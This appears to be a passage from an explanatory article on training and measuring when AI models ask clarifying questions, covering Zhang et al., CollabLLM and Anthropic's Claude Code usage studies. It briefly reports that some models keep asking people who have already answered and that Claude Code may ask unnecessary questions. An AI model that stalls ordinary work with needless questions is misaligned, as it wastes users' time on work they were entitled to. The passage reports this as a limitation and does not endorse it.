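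$$\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$$

higher. Now suppose that each person answers the question and sees the recommendation that follows. The question leads to the right flight for all ten people, while the guess is right for only seven, so the question should get the higher reward.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about training on single replies. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as speculation. Neither experiment tests whether this training makes a model ask less than before. The training also can't be the only influence on current models, since some keep asking people who have already answered.

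### Giving a question credit for what follows

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to take the next turns of a conversation into account. A simulated user answers the model's clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and the question earns credit if that answer is the one the user wanted. When several users mean different things, the model learns to prefer the response that satisfies the most of them. Training favours a direct answer if it does equally well, so asking earns no extra credit when everyone means the same thing.

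They tested the models on 1,960 short factual questions, of which about 60% were ambiguous. The score, called F1, combines how many of the expected answers the model gave with how many of its answers were right. These are the results for Llama 3:

| What the model learned to do | How often it asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Never | 24.8 |
| Ask, by copying examples | Always | 31.5 |
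| Ask, with further training on judgements of single replies | Always | 30.9 |
| Ask, with further training on the final answers | Always | 36.5 |
| Choose whether to ask, with training on the final answers | 57% | 29.1 |

Judging questions by the final answer clearly produced better questions than judging them as single replies, but it did much less to teach a model when to ask. A Llama 2 model that decided when to ask scored 24.3, while one that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4.

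Asking probably helps less with real people, because the simulated user already knew the correct answer and could hint at it. Someone who really wants to know who played a part in a film can't do that. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still give strong hints. That might explain why asking raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions from 31.2 to 42.9, when there should have been nothing to clarify.

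CollabLLM looks further ahead. For each possible reply, it simulates how the conversation might continue and rewards the reply for the result:

$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length},\, 1) + \text{engagement}\big]$$

The average is over the simulated conversations. Length is how much the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Another language model grades how engaging the conversation was. A question can therefore lead to a high reward if it saves the user from reading three wrong drafts, but a needless question lowers the reward by making the conversation longer.

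Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the original model, with and without an instruction to ask questions. A language model simulated the user in all three tasks.

| Model | Similarity of the document to the target (BLEU score) | Programs that passed the tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
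| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper summarises this as an average improvement of 18.5% relative to the model that was told to ask. The absolute gains were about two to four points. Telling the model to ask helped somewhat, but it sometimes asked unnecessarily. The trained model also scored much higher for interactivity, though this is less impressive because a similar grade was part of the reward.

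This project also tested its method on real people, unlike most research on clarification. In one study, 201 people wrote documents with help from either CollabLLM or a model without this training. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time. We can't tell how much of this came from its questions, because it also offered more suggestions.

### What happens in real use

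Simulated users don't lose patience or quit, so records of real use are valuable even though they are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

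A separate sample of 500,000 completed turns showed why it stopped. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Just under half of the stops, those in the first and third rows, were mainly about what the person wanted. Many of the others were requests for facts or access, which the assistant would have needed even if it had known the person's preferences perfectly.

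People interrupted Claude for different reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, and the person had changed their requirements in only 5%. Claude itself classified both sets of reasons, so the exact shares are uncertain.

A sensible agent would ask more on harder tasks, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may also affect how often it asks. The study doesn't show whether people found the questions useful or whether Claude should have asked at other times. Tests like AgentAbstain can show when an agent should have asked, because their designers know which tasks are unclear, but they can't measure how often unclear tasks come up in practice.

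The same study suggests that people rely more on corrections as they gain experience. In about 20% of sessions, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to let the agent act and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action first. Anthropic found that among its own staff, Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

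A coding agent has to fill in many details without asking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each message from a user set off around ten actions. If Claude had asked about every choice, answering would have taken up much of the time it was meant to save. Most users probably don't care what a file is called, but they may care a lot about some of the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made for them.

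Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. But it warns that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

Letting an agent act first suits software particularly well, because people can test a program and often restore the previous version if it fails. Anthropic sampled uses of Claude from its service for outside developers. About half were software engineering, and only 0.8% of actions across the whole sample appeared to be irreversible. Buying a non-refundable ticket would be an example of an irreversible action.
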